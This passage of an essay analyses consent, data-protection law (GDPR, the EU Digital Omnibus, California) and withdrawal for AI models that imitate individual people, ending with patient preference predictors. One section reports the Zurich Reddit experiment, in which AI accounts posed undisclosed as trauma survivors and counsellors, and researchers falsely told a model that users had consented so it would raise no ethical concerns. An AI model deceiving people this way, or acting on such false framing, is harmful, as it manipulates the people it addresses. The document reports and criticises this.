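The model predicts that Ilse votes for a left-wing party. This prediction is personal data, even if it is wrong, because the company has linked it to her. The EDPB states that information drawn from a model can be personal data even when statistical inference has made it inaccurate.

The prediction is probably special category data too. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's 2022 decision in Case C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Each declaration named the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could work out the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the names counted as processing special category data, even though the declarations didn't state anyone's orientation.

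Two later rulings apply even more directly to predictions. In the Meta case, the Court held that the stricter protection applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, it held that an order counts as health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. So a company that predicts how people vote can't defend itself by saying that its model is right only 70% of the time.

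The Court hasn't settled how far this goes. A language model can infer religion from a request for a quiet room and a question about wine, so a very broad reading would make almost every message special category data. Hardly any hotel could then run a booking system without explicit consent, which would make the rule unworkable. A sensible limit would be to apply the rule only if the company draws the sensitive conclusion or designed the system to draw it. This would exclude a hotel that merely stores the request, but it would usually cover a personal value model, because its users want to know what people think about abortion, immigration or religion.

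Ilse's consent therefore needs to cover the predictions as well as the interview. If the form mentioned only "market research on household spending", she has not explicitly consented to the company predicting her vote.

### The sale

In the Banco Popular case, the Court also held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who has it. It remains personal for whoever holds the key, but a recipient who can't identify anybody from it would have no GDPR duties for that data.

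The test is which methods of identification a recipient is reasonably likely to use. In a 2016 ruling on internet addresses, the Court excluded methods that the law forbids or that take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. With language models, identification attempts take very little of any of these. Each attempt in Li's experiment cost 50 cents or less. At that price, a buyer could search for all 1,052 participants in a bank the size of Stanford's for under $530. Most of the searches would fail, but the buyer would have to run them to find out which people it could identify.

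An insurer might be able to identify the person in the transcript without searching the web, because its own claims may include a back operation on a 52-year-old bus driver in Ghent. That probably makes the transcript personal data when the insurer holds it. The same transcript might not be personal data for a games company with no such records, so buyers can't rely on a seller's assurance that the data is anonymous.

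If the insurer can identify Ilse, it needs its own lawful basis, and it can rely on the consent she gave the research company only if that consent covered the insurer's use. The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, if the insurer refused Ilse a policy mainly because her model made her seem careless about her health, the research company could be responsible as well.

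If the research company built the model unlawfully, for example by hiding the planned sale, regulators could fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the dataset or retrain the model, as the law firm CMS explains in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. A buyer that uses a model containing personal data should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the buyer's planned use is riskier.

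The EDPB makes an exception for a model that is anonymous by the time somebody uses it. The GDPR no longer applies to such a model, so its unlawful origin doesn't make later use unlawful. This could let a company keep some of the benefit of data it should never have collected. The exception doesn't help a company that wants to keep the model of Ilse, because a model that answers as Ilse can't be anonymous.

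### What Ilse can demand

Her rights against the research company depend partly on its lawful basis.

| What Ilse wants | If the company relies on consent | If it relies on legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| To see the transcript and stored predictions | She can | She can |
| To correct inaccurate data | She can | She can |
| To stop the company using her data | She can withdraw consent for any reason | She can object, but the company may continue if it has compelling grounds |
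| To take her data to another company | She can, for the data she provided | She has no such right |
| To have her data deleted | She can after withdrawing, unless the company has another lawful ground | She can after a successful objection |

Companies can't refuse an objection to direct marketing, so Ilse could always stop a shop from using a model of her to choose which advertisements to show her.

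These rights were written for stored records and don't fit models well. Ilse can ask for every prediction the company has saved, but it may have saved only 40 answers from a model that could produce thousands. It isn't clear that she can make the company run the model on a new question and show her the result. If the model is a set of weights, a copy would be useless to her.

Correction is also awkward. If the company has recorded that she votes for the left and she doesn't, she has a good case for changing the record. But the company might reply that it recorded only a prediction, which the model did make. A sensible solution would be to add her own answer to the file, which would be more accurate than the prediction.

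Her position against the insurer is weaker if it really can't identify her, because she would have to reveal which transcript is hers before it could act on a request. That would give the insurer the information the code was hiding.

### When an acquaintance builds the model

Ilse's ex-husband has ten years of her messages and a free program that turns them into a persona skill. The GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its drafters gave letters, address books and social networking as examples.

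Two older rulings show how narrow this exemption is. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that it didn't cover what Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had written about fellow parishioners on her website, because anyone online could read it. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption didn't cover a Czech man's home security camera because it also filmed the street.

If the ex-husband put Ilse's skill file in a public gallery, he would be in much the same position as Lindqvist. Using it at work wouldn't be purely personal either. But if he keeps it on his own laptop and asks it every evening whether she misses him, the exemption probably applies. If it does, Ilse would have no right under the GDPR to see the model, correct it or have it deleted. Other laws, such as those on harassment, would help her only if he did more than build the model.

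The cases in between are unsettled, such as when he shares the file with three relatives or uses the model to prepare for a custody dispute. The usual test is how far the information spreads. This works for an address book but less well for a model, because the user can learn something intimate about Ilse without showing it to anybody.

The exemption covers the individual but not the company that provides the tool. If he uploads the messages to an AI service, the company still has duties under the GDPR. But it may not know that the messages concern Ilse, who may not know that the company has them.

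Germany proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" users of data. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, observers consider this unrealistic, and even some of Germany's allies don't support it.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's laws on data and AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the data part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The table compares the Commission's proposals, as summarised in Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, with the Council's text, as described in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

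| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Data isn't personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person | Unchanged |
| Coded data | The Commission could set technical criteria | Not personal for a third party that can't identify the person; the EDPB gives guidance |
| AI and legitimate interests | A new article confirms that companies can rely on them | Kept, with safeguards and a right to object |
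| Sensitive data in AI training | A new exception | Only for incidental leftovers, which companies must delete when they find them |

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the Commission's definition, saying the law "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The member states had also opposed the change since February and kept to that position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But the Council's new rule on coded data would give companies part of what the Commission had wanted, by putting the Court's reasoning in the Banco Popular case into the GDPR.

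EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, by a network of digital rights groups, explains the objection to making the law depend on who holds the data. Data passes through long chains of companies, and the same file could be personal for one company and not for the next. Each company would have to reassess the file whenever somebody combined it with other data. The Council's text addresses part of this objection. The data becomes personal again if a recipient passes it to someone who can identify the person, and a company that handles data on another's behalf is always covered by the GDPR. An AI company that merely runs the model for the research company therefore couldn't claim that Ilse's coded transcript was outside the law.

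The final version of the clause on AI, Article 88bis, would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. Many already do so, but the law has been uncertain. A Council draft from May removed the clause, and a September compromise restored it, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*.

#### The dispute over AI and legitimate interests

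The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful. The rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts they wrote decades ago. The group considers the safeguards the Council added empty because they refer to duties that already exist. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most, since they hold the most data.

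"Automatically" seems too strong. As Cornelißen reads the text, companies must still weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. But a regulator would find it harder to rule against a company once the law named AI development as something legitimate interests can cover. The right to object is also weaker in the Council's text than in the Commission's original clause, which would have let people object unconditionally. The Council's text refers to the ordinary right, which lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

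The best argument for the change is that the present law is unclear. Barczentewicz (2026) makes this argument in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that favours the reform. He points out that the EDPB's opinion leaves regulators broad discretion, so a developer can't know in advance whether its training is lawful. He also argues that anyone who trains a model on much of the web will inevitably collect some sensitive data. Developers could hardly get explicit consent from everybody whose illness appears in an old forum post.

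These arguments are about general language models and are much weaker for a model of one person. The company that interviewed Ilse knows whose data it has, so it can ask for her consent. The exception for leftover sensitive data collected incidentally wouldn't cover predicting her vote, because the company would be seeking that information on purpose. Under the Council's text, a company would still generally need explicit consent to model someone's politics, religion or health.

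The change would matter more for models of spending, temperament or working habits, which needn't involve special category data. An employer that wanted a persona skill of a departing engineer could cite Article 88bis and leave it to her to object. Her objection might be less likely to succeed than it would be today, although the employer would still have to show that it needed her messages.

The law has not changed yet. The European Parliament must settle its own position, which it plans to do in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported complaints concerned trade secrets and cookie rules, so its vote wasn't a protest against the AI clause.

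Two members lead Parliament's work. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Ströbele Romero reported in October that they were working through more than 1,500 amendments, so the final text could differ a good deal from the Council's.

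### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal rules cover particular areas, such as medical records held by hospitals and data that websites collect from young children. About twenty states have broader privacy laws. If Ilse lived in a state without one, her rights over a market research interview would depend mostly on her contract with the company.

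California's law fits personal value models unusually well. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. Since January 2025, the law has also stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A Californian company therefore can't argue that a model falls outside the law merely because it consists of weights. The GDPR is less clear, because the same conclusion depends on the EDPB's opinion and a case-by-case assessment.

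The rights are weaker. The law applies only to businesses that are large or trade heavily in personal data, and they usually don't need consent to build a model of an adult. They have to give notice, and people can then ask to see their information, correct it, stop its sale or limit some uses of sensitive information. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see information includes inferences the business made itself. But the right to deletion covers information the business collected from the person, so a company could argue that it may delete Ilse's interview and keep its conclusions about her.

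### The view that current law is closest to

European law is closest to the rights view. Ilse can inspect her data, correct it, export part of it and stop its use, which is most of what Bonagiri and colleagues want. The main gap is control over what a model may do in her name. The GDPR requires consent to be specific but has no separate rule for a model that negotiates or sends messages on someone's behalf.

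Neither European nor Californian law makes Ilse the owner of the model of her values. The right to take her data elsewhere is the closest thing to ownership, but under the GDPR it covers what she told the company, not what the company inferred. Exemptions for scientific work give some support for research access, but they depend on safeguards and don't cover ordinary market research.

European law is also closer to the prohibition view than the debate over Onwurah's bill suggests. A company already needs explicit consent for most models of people's politics, religion or health, and the UK has kept that requirement. Her bill would extend it to ordinary data. The Council, in contrast, would make it easier under EU law for companies to build a model from ordinary data first and deal with objections later.

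## What survey participants have agreed to and whether they can withdraw

Survey archives hold decades of answers from people who signed a consent form before anyone could build a model of them. On the usual form, the research team states a purpose, such as studying household finances or political attitudes. It promises confidentiality, which typically means nobody will publish a name next to an answer. It also explains that other researchers may receive the answers without names or addresses. Participants can skip questions and stop whenever they like.

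Older consent forms won't mention a model that answers as the participant, so anyone who wants to build one from archived survey responses has to rely on general rules about reusing research data. These rules differ between countries and between universities and companies.

### American research rules

The Common Rule is a set of US regulations for research that a federal agency conducts or supports. A university team with a federal grant has to follow it, but a market research firm spending its own money doesn't. Under the current version, printed in HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a document from the US health department, most surveys and interviews are exempt from the formal consent requirements. A study qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

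- The researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily show who gave them.
- Disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The answers are identifiable, but an ethics board has checked the privacy protections.

A two-hour life interview that covers arrests and illnesses would probably fail the second condition and might fail the first, so it would need review by the ethics board.

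Researchers can reuse an old survey without consent if they record the information without details that readily identify the participants, don't contact them and don't try to re-identify them. An academic with a de-identified file of 10,000 respondents could therefore build a model of each one without asking any of them, under the same exemption that covers ordinary statistical analysis of the file.

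When a non-exempt study collects identifiable information, its consent form must say either that researchers may remove the identifiers and use or share the data for other studies without asking again, or that they will never do so. A participant who was promised that the data wouldn't be reused this way has a clear objection to a model built from it. If the form allowed reuse, the builder has some justification, but only for "future research studies", which wouldn't include selling the model to an advertiser.

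If the builder needs to keep the data identifiable, broad consent is one option. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. It must also include who might do them and for how long, which can be indefinitely. Participants must learn that they won't hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them. The reasonable-person test is a good one for value models because someone who agreed to "research on attitudes to work" would expect new analyses of her answers, but probably wouldn't expect a stranger to ask a model of her about abortion.

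The other option is for an ethics board to waive the consent requirement. It can do this if the research carries minimal risk, doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The board can't grant a waiver for someone who was offered broad consent and refused, so researchers who expect many refusals have a reason not to ask for broad consent.

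Two other parts of the Common Rule could matter more as models improve. Its definition of a human subject includes a living person about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information. Predicting how a named participant votes arguably generates such information, even if the researcher never meets her. Federal agencies must also reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and list techniques that can make data identifiable. Language models that search the web seem like strong candidates for that list.

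### European and British research law

Under the GDPR, consent must normally be for a specific purpose, but Recital 33, an explanatory note to the regulation, relaxes this for science. Researchers often can't name every purpose when they collect data, so people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the project meets recognised ethical standards. People should also be able to agree to only some areas or parts of a project. The EDPB interpreted the recital narrowly in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It said that researchers who start with a general description of their purpose should ask for consent again as the project becomes more definite, and that they should take particular care with sensitive data.

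The GDPR also treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, but Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use as little personal data as they can, replace names with codes where feasible, and use data that identifies nobody if it would serve the purpose. National laws may limit people's rights to see or correct their data, or to object to its use, if those rights would seriously impair the research. The right to deletion has a similar exception, but it would rarely justify keeping a personal value model, because losing one model out of 500 usually wouldn't seriously harm a study.

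Under these rules, a company benefits if its surveys are classed as scientific research. Commercial researchers took part when the EDPB consulted on guidelines for such research in 2026. Their responses include *A response to the EDPB's Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data* (2026) from EFAMRO and Esomar, two market research associations, and *EDPB Guidelines 1/2026 on the processing of personal data* from ADM, an association of about 80 private German institutes.

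Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by moving consent to an area of research from an explanatory note into the law. Such consent is valid if researchers couldn't fully identify their purposes at the time, followed the ethical standards of their field and, where possible, let people agree to only part of the research. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial work. Researchers also don't have to tell people about a new research use of their data if doing so would take disproportionate effort. A British firm with an old survey panel could therefore argue that it may build models of the panel's members without writing to them all.

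British law doesn't extend these exceptions to research that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Except in approved medical research, they also don't cover using a person's data to make decisions about that person. A model that helps estimate public support for a pension reform could qualify, but the same model couldn't if a lender used it to decide whether to give a panel member a loan.

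### Professional codes

Commercial researchers also follow codes of conduct, several of which now mention AI. In June 2026 the members of AAPOR, the American association of public opinion researchers, amended theirs. Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), digital twins and other AI-generated respondents are not "participants". Researchers must label them as AI-made and explain how the answers were generated, and may not call the result a poll. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership* (2026) presents this as a clear distinction between people and AI-generated data.

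The distinction protects readers of polls, but it does little for the person a twin is based on. She has to rely on the code's general rules, which entitle her to honest information about how researchers will use data that identifies her. If they pass such data on for another purpose, they must also pass on the conditions she agreed to. Before releasing anything that might identify her, they must consider what AI tools can do. However, AAPOR expects its members to share de-identified datasets on request, normally within a year of publishing the findings. The code has no rule about asking people before modelling them, so an outside researcher could request such a dataset and build twins from it.

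More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise the international code published by ICC/ESOMAR (2025). The code defines a synthetic persona as a digital representation that mimics "real people or groups", which covers a personal value model. Researchers must tell a client when they use one, and must tell an interviewee if a synthetic persona is asking the questions. No clause specifically requires them to tell the person the persona imitates, although their general duty to explain how they will use personal data arguably does.

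The ICC/ESOMAR code allows researchers to reuse data only if the new use fits the original purpose and nobody ruled it out when the data was collected. Researchers must also respect any individual's request not to use her data for other purposes. That right helps only people who know that a firm plans to reuse their answers.

The clearest guidance is in MRS and Esomar's *Client Data, AI, and the Boundaries of Consent*, a note from the British and international associations about training AI on research data. They call participants' consent "the upstream constraint on everything done with the data afterwards", and apply it to anonymised and synthetic outputs too. An agency that clicks "accept" on a software supplier's terms can't give the supplier rights that participants never gave the agency. They also warn that suppliers may use phrases such as "benchmarking" or "internal analyses" to cover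 model training. The note has less force than a code, but a firm that ignored it would struggle to claim it was following normal practice.

### Whether old answers permit new ones

Companies are already building twins from past surveys. In *Synthetic customers earn their stripes*, the consultancy Bain & Company describes building twins from individual respondents' historical data. Bain tested them on tasks from an earlier study that it had left out of their data, and reports that they reproduced about 90% of the key outcomes. *From Judgment Day to Genisys* (Moore, Ozorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of AI "clones" of real respondents at the polling company Ipsos UK.

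The argument that the original consent covers building a twin is that it extends what statisticians already do. When someone leaves a question about income blank, they often estimate the answer from her age, job and education. This is called imputation, and researchers don't normally ask for separate permission to do it. A twin also estimates missing answers from known ones, but for many more questions. If researchers publish only combined results, the estimate doesn't affect her, and it serves the purpose she agreed to, which was learning about people like her.

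Asking again would also damage the data. Some panel members have moved or lost interest, and those who reply will differ from those who don't. Suppose refugees make up 10% of a panel, and 40% of them agree to be modelled, compared with 80% of everyone else. Their share of the twins would be

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.40}{0.10\times 0.40+0.90\times 0.80}\approx 5.3\%$$

or about half their share of the panel. Researchers can give the remaining refugees more weight, but this doesn't help if the ones who refused hold different views.

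The case against building a twin from survey answers starts with the right to skip a question. AAPOR's members pledge that participants may freely decide "whether to answer any question or item presented to them", so participants consent to a survey one question at a time. A twin takes away that choice for every later question, and it can even answer the ones a participant skipped. Imputation also fills in skipped answers, but the statistician estimates a known list of items for a particular analysis, while any new user of a twin can ask it new questions.

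A participant also can't judge a risk that didn't exist when she signed. An article in Quirk's, a market research magazine, argues that informed consent has to change once answers help machines imitate human thought. The German Socio-Economic Panel began in 1984, when nobody could have told participants about language models. Kinzinger and Hartmann kept the panel's refugee and migrant samples when they built their twins, for the good scientific reason that this preserved the panel's diversity. Recent recruitment has drawn heavily on people from Ukraine and Syria. But a refugee who tells a survey about his job and his German lessons might well refuse to let a model answer whether he would go home if his benefits were cut. A government could use the combined answers to design a policy he opposes, even if nobody identifies him.

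That last harm isn't special to twins, because a government can also use an ordinary survey against the people who took part. The better objection is that the list of questions a twin can be asked is open-ended. The original consent can reasonably cover a twin if the archive controls it, researchers ask only about the original study's topics, and they see only answers combined across twins. It shouldn't cover questions the person skipped, answers from one person's twin, or sale to a company. For those uses, the builder should ask the person for consent again and treat silence as refusal.

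The contract between an archive and its users can limit what researchers do with participants' answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann's data licence ruled out commercial models that run on a company's servers. They ran open-weight models on their own hardware instead, so the answers didn't go to an AI company. Archives could add a clause on which questions researchers may ask AI models of participants.

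### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Participants can also receive conflicting messages within one study. In December 2025 Anthropic published the 1,250 interviews about AI at work that three research teams later used to test whether participants could be re-identified. When Li reported the problem a day after the release, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous.

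The interview script for general workers gave a different impression. The AI interviewer told them that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you" and that Anthropic would use the insights to understand AI's role at work. Both statements can be literally true, because Anthropic published the transcripts without attributing them to anyone. But people heard the reassurance just as they were deciding how frank to be. In the scientist interviews, which Li studied, some participants criticised their colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules.

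Li suggested that Anthropic withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. The company instead changed the dataset's description to make clear that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts. It had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

Anthropic hasn't published the full consent process, so outsiders can't tell how prominently it mentioned publication. If the form stated plainly that anyone could download the full conversation, the company can fairly defend publishing it. The script is harder to defend, because Anthropic could easily have changed it to "we will publish this conversation, and someone may work out who you are". Li quotes the script for general workers, but the six people Li matched were scientists, so the quotation doesn't show what those six were told.

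Publication also makes withdrawal nearly useless. Anthropic could delete a transcript from its own page, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy and could turn it into a persona skill. People who agree to publication therefore risk being modelled without having agreed to that.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers did not ask the Reddit users they studied for consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without revealing that an AI had written them. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

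For one group of posts, a second language model read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The software then tailored its argument to that profile. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so that it wouldn't raise ethical concerns.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers argued that the study had social value because someone with bad intentions could do the same, and that asking for consent first would have spoiled the test. Both points have some merit, but neither explains why the team needed real people's profiles. In the draft results, the tailored comments changed the poster's mind about 18% of the time and the untailored AI comments about 17%, so profiling added almost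 nothing. The team could have tested profiling on volunteers who agreed in advance to receive messages without knowing which ones an AI had written.

A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university later formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

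The American rules would have covered the comments but perhaps not the profiles. Posting arguments to change people's minds is an intervention, and the exemption for harmless interventions requires people to agree beforehand, including to any deception. But researchers may read public posts and infer the writer's politics without consent, because the information is publicly available. Someone could therefore build value models of the forum's members from their posts without breaking the rules, provided they never used the models to write to anyone.

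### How many people would agree

There is little direct evidence on how many people mind being modelled. The small studies of chatbot users suggest that people's comfort depends heavily on who receives the results. The 1,052 Americans in the Stanford study agreed to be modelled, but they had volunteered for a paid study, so we can't tell from them what proportion of an ordinary panel would agree.

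A panel could find out by adding one question, worded differently for two random groups of 1,000 members. It would ask one group whether researchers may use their answers "to predict how you would respond to other questions", and the other whether researchers may build "a digital twin of you". The difference between the groups would be accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points. If far fewer people agreed to the twin, agreeing to the milder wording would be weak evidence of consent to a twin. The results would also show which kinds of people refuse most often, and so how far a panel of twins would misrepresent the population.

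### What withdrawal can remove

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. Under the Common Rule, participants may stop taking part at any time without penalty, but the text doesn't explicitly require researchers to destroy data they already have. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires deletion if it is feasible and doesn't compromise results that researchers have already collected or analysed.

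Researchers can keep these promises only if they can find the participant's record. AAPOR tells researchers to destroy identifiers as soon as they no longer need them. This protects participants from exposure, but if a participant asks to withdraw five years later, the researchers may not know which record is hers. A simple fix is to give each participant a random code at the interview and store it with her data. She can then withdraw by sending the code, and the researchers don't have to keep her name.

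How much withdrawal achieves after that depends on how the builder made the model.

| How the builder made the model | What the builder has to do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript in a prompt | Delete the transcript and saved answers | The AI company's logs, and answers other researchers downloaded |
| Persona skill | Delete the file, its old versions and the source messages | Copies that other people installed |
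| Weights trained on one person | Delete the weights | Copies |
| Weights trained on many people | Retrain without the person | Copies of the old weights, and results already published |

Copies are the main obstacle to withdrawal in the first three cases, so a builder that shares files needs at least a list of recipients and a contract that requires them to delete data on request.

For weights trained on many people's answers, the alternative to retraining is *unlearning*, methods that try to remove the effect of some of the training data. A common method reverses the usual training by adjusting the weights to make one person's answers less likely, while further training on other people's answers is meant to preserve everything else.

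In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues released TOFU, a test that resembles removing people from a value model. They invented 200 authors, trained a language model on 20 questions and answers about each, and tried to make it forget some of the authors. None of the standard methods they tried made the model behave as if it had never been trained on those authors.

Later tests suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, and found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed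 facts that the retraining hadn't mentioned. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

These results are about two years old, and methods may have improved. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list unlearning among the remedies available after collection, but urge developers to obtain consent and limit sensitive data from the start. They also note that most privacy research has used fairly small models. A builder shouldn't promise to remove someone by unlearning unless it can show that the method works on its own model. The most convincing check is to compare the result with a model retrained without that person's data, but a builder that has retrained the model can use it instead of unlearning.

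Retraining a whole language model is very expensive, but a value model may need only a new adapter, and the Stanford team trained five adapters just to test its method. A builder could block a participant's model on the day she withdraws and retrain the adapter every three months without the data of everyone who has left.

A builder can reduce the work further by dividing participants into groups and training a separate adapter on each, an approach that Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2019. With ten groups, one withdrawal requires retraining one adapter. If $k$ people withdraw at random, the expected number of adapters to retrain is

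$$10\left(1-0.9^{k}\right)$$

That gives about four adapters for five withdrawals and nearly nine for twenty, so the saving disappears if many people leave at once. Each adapter is also trained on only a tenth of the participants, which may make its predictions less accurate.

No method of removing a participant's data can undo a finding that has already been reported. If a newspaper has reported that 61% of simulated voters support a tax, deleting one voter's model doesn't change the article. That seems acceptable when the result combines data from hundreds of people, but researchers should tell participants about it beforehand.

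### A consent form for a personal value model

A form for a new panel could avoid most of these disputes by describing the model in ordinary words. The right-hand column gives possible wording for a university panel. The builder would have to change this wording if the facts were different, and should promise only what it can do.

| What the form has to settle | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| What the team will build | "We will build a computer model that answers questions as if it were you, including questions we never asked you." |
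| An example | "A researcher might ask it how you would vote, or whether you would report a colleague for stealing." |
| Accuracy | "It will often be wrong about you. We will show you some of its answers before you decide who may use it." |
| Forbidden subjects | "It will not answer questions you skipped, or any subject you list here." |
| Users | "University researchers may see results for groups of at least 50 people. Nobody outside our team will see your model's own answers, and we will not sell it." |
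| Where the data goes | "The model runs on our computers. We do not send your interview to an AI company." |
| Anonymity | "We remove your name, but someone who knows you might still recognise your story." |
| Other people | "Please do not name friends or relatives. We will delete details that identify them." |
| Time limit | "We will delete the model after five years unless you agree to keep it." |
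| Withdrawal | "Send us your code and we will switch off your model within two days, and remove your data from any shared model within three months. We cannot change published results." |
| Death or incapacity | "Tell us whether we should delete the model if you die or can no longer decide for yourself." |

The interviewer's script has to match the consent form. If a human or AI interviewer promises more privacy than the form provides, the participant's consent is unreliable.

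Participants must also sign separately for the survey and the model. Those who refuse to be modelled should still be able to answer the same questions for the same payment and stay on the panel. Otherwise people who need the money will sign for both, and those running the panel won't learn how many of them objected.

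## Models that speak for people who have died or lost capacity

Hardly anyone has left instructions for a model of them if they die or can no longer make decisions. Once that happens, they can't correct the model, withdraw consent or object to its answers, which is a problem for all four views on who should decide.

If people own their models, their heirs inherit them, including those who would profit from a particular answer. Enforceable rights would need someone else to enforce them once a person has died or lost capacity. The research-access view relies on participants who can still withdraw, and the Common Rule protects only the living. Stanford promised to honour removal requests for 25 years, but more than 200 of its 1,052 participants will probably die in that time, if their ages match those of American adults. A ban on modelling without explicit consent would be simpler, but Onwurah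 suggests exempting the dead. A strict ban would also stop a hospital from using a model to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

### Guessing what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive.

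Doctors in many countries ask relatives for a *substituted judgment*, meaning the choice the patient would make if she could. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), even close relatives rarely predict more than 68% of a patient's choices correctly. Many also find the responsibility very distressing.

Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a patient preference predictor, which would survey the public about hypothetical treatments and predict a patient's choice from people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that S's choice should depend on her own values and not on those of other young women. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. It is a language model fine-tuned on some or all of the following:

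- the patient's emails, blog posts and social media, along with past treatment decisions and transcribed talks with doctors;
- answers she gave, while well, to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- her choices in a series of trade-offs, perhaps presented as a phone game;
- answers from relatives about what she would want, probably collected after she lost capacity;
- survey or health data from the wider population, as a starting point.

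The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much say she would give her family, and how strongly she felt about each. Repeating medical material more often during training could give it more weight.

Earp and colleagues would even use purchasing and browsing histories if they could gather them ethically. That is hard to reconcile with data minimisation, since a patient's answers about pain and dependence are likely to be more useful than years of shopping records. But few people record such answers, so for someone like S the emails may be the only evidence available.

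### Whether a prediction respects the patient

If respecting a patient's autonomy means choosing what she would have chosen, using the most accurate predictor respects it best. If how the choice is predicted also matters, the P4 still improves on a predictor based on demographics because it uses her own words. Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives aren't required to appreciate them either. A husband who correctly reports what his wife told him last week respects her wishes even if he never understood her reasons.

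The comparison is only partly fair because the husband is reporting a decision his wife made, whereas the P4 may infer one from messages about something else. It would be fairer to compare the P4 with a husband who is guessing, in which case it only needs to predict her decision more accurately than he does.

The bioethicist Marco Annoni objects that autonomy means making one's own decisions, not having one's predicted preferences satisfied. Diaz Milian (2025) accepts this criticism and proposes a living will written with the P4's help. The model would draft answers while the patient was well, and she could correct and approve them. This seems the best use of the technology, because the document records her decision and she can catch the model's mistakes. Such a will wouldn't have helped S, who at 26 had little reason to write one.

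A patient may also care how others find out what she wants. She might accept a prediction based on her medical records but object to a hospital searching her messages. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) or exclude certain sources. If nobody asked a patient before she lost capacity, they list four options without choosing among them: getting a relative's consent, using only public information, going ahead anyway, or not building the model.

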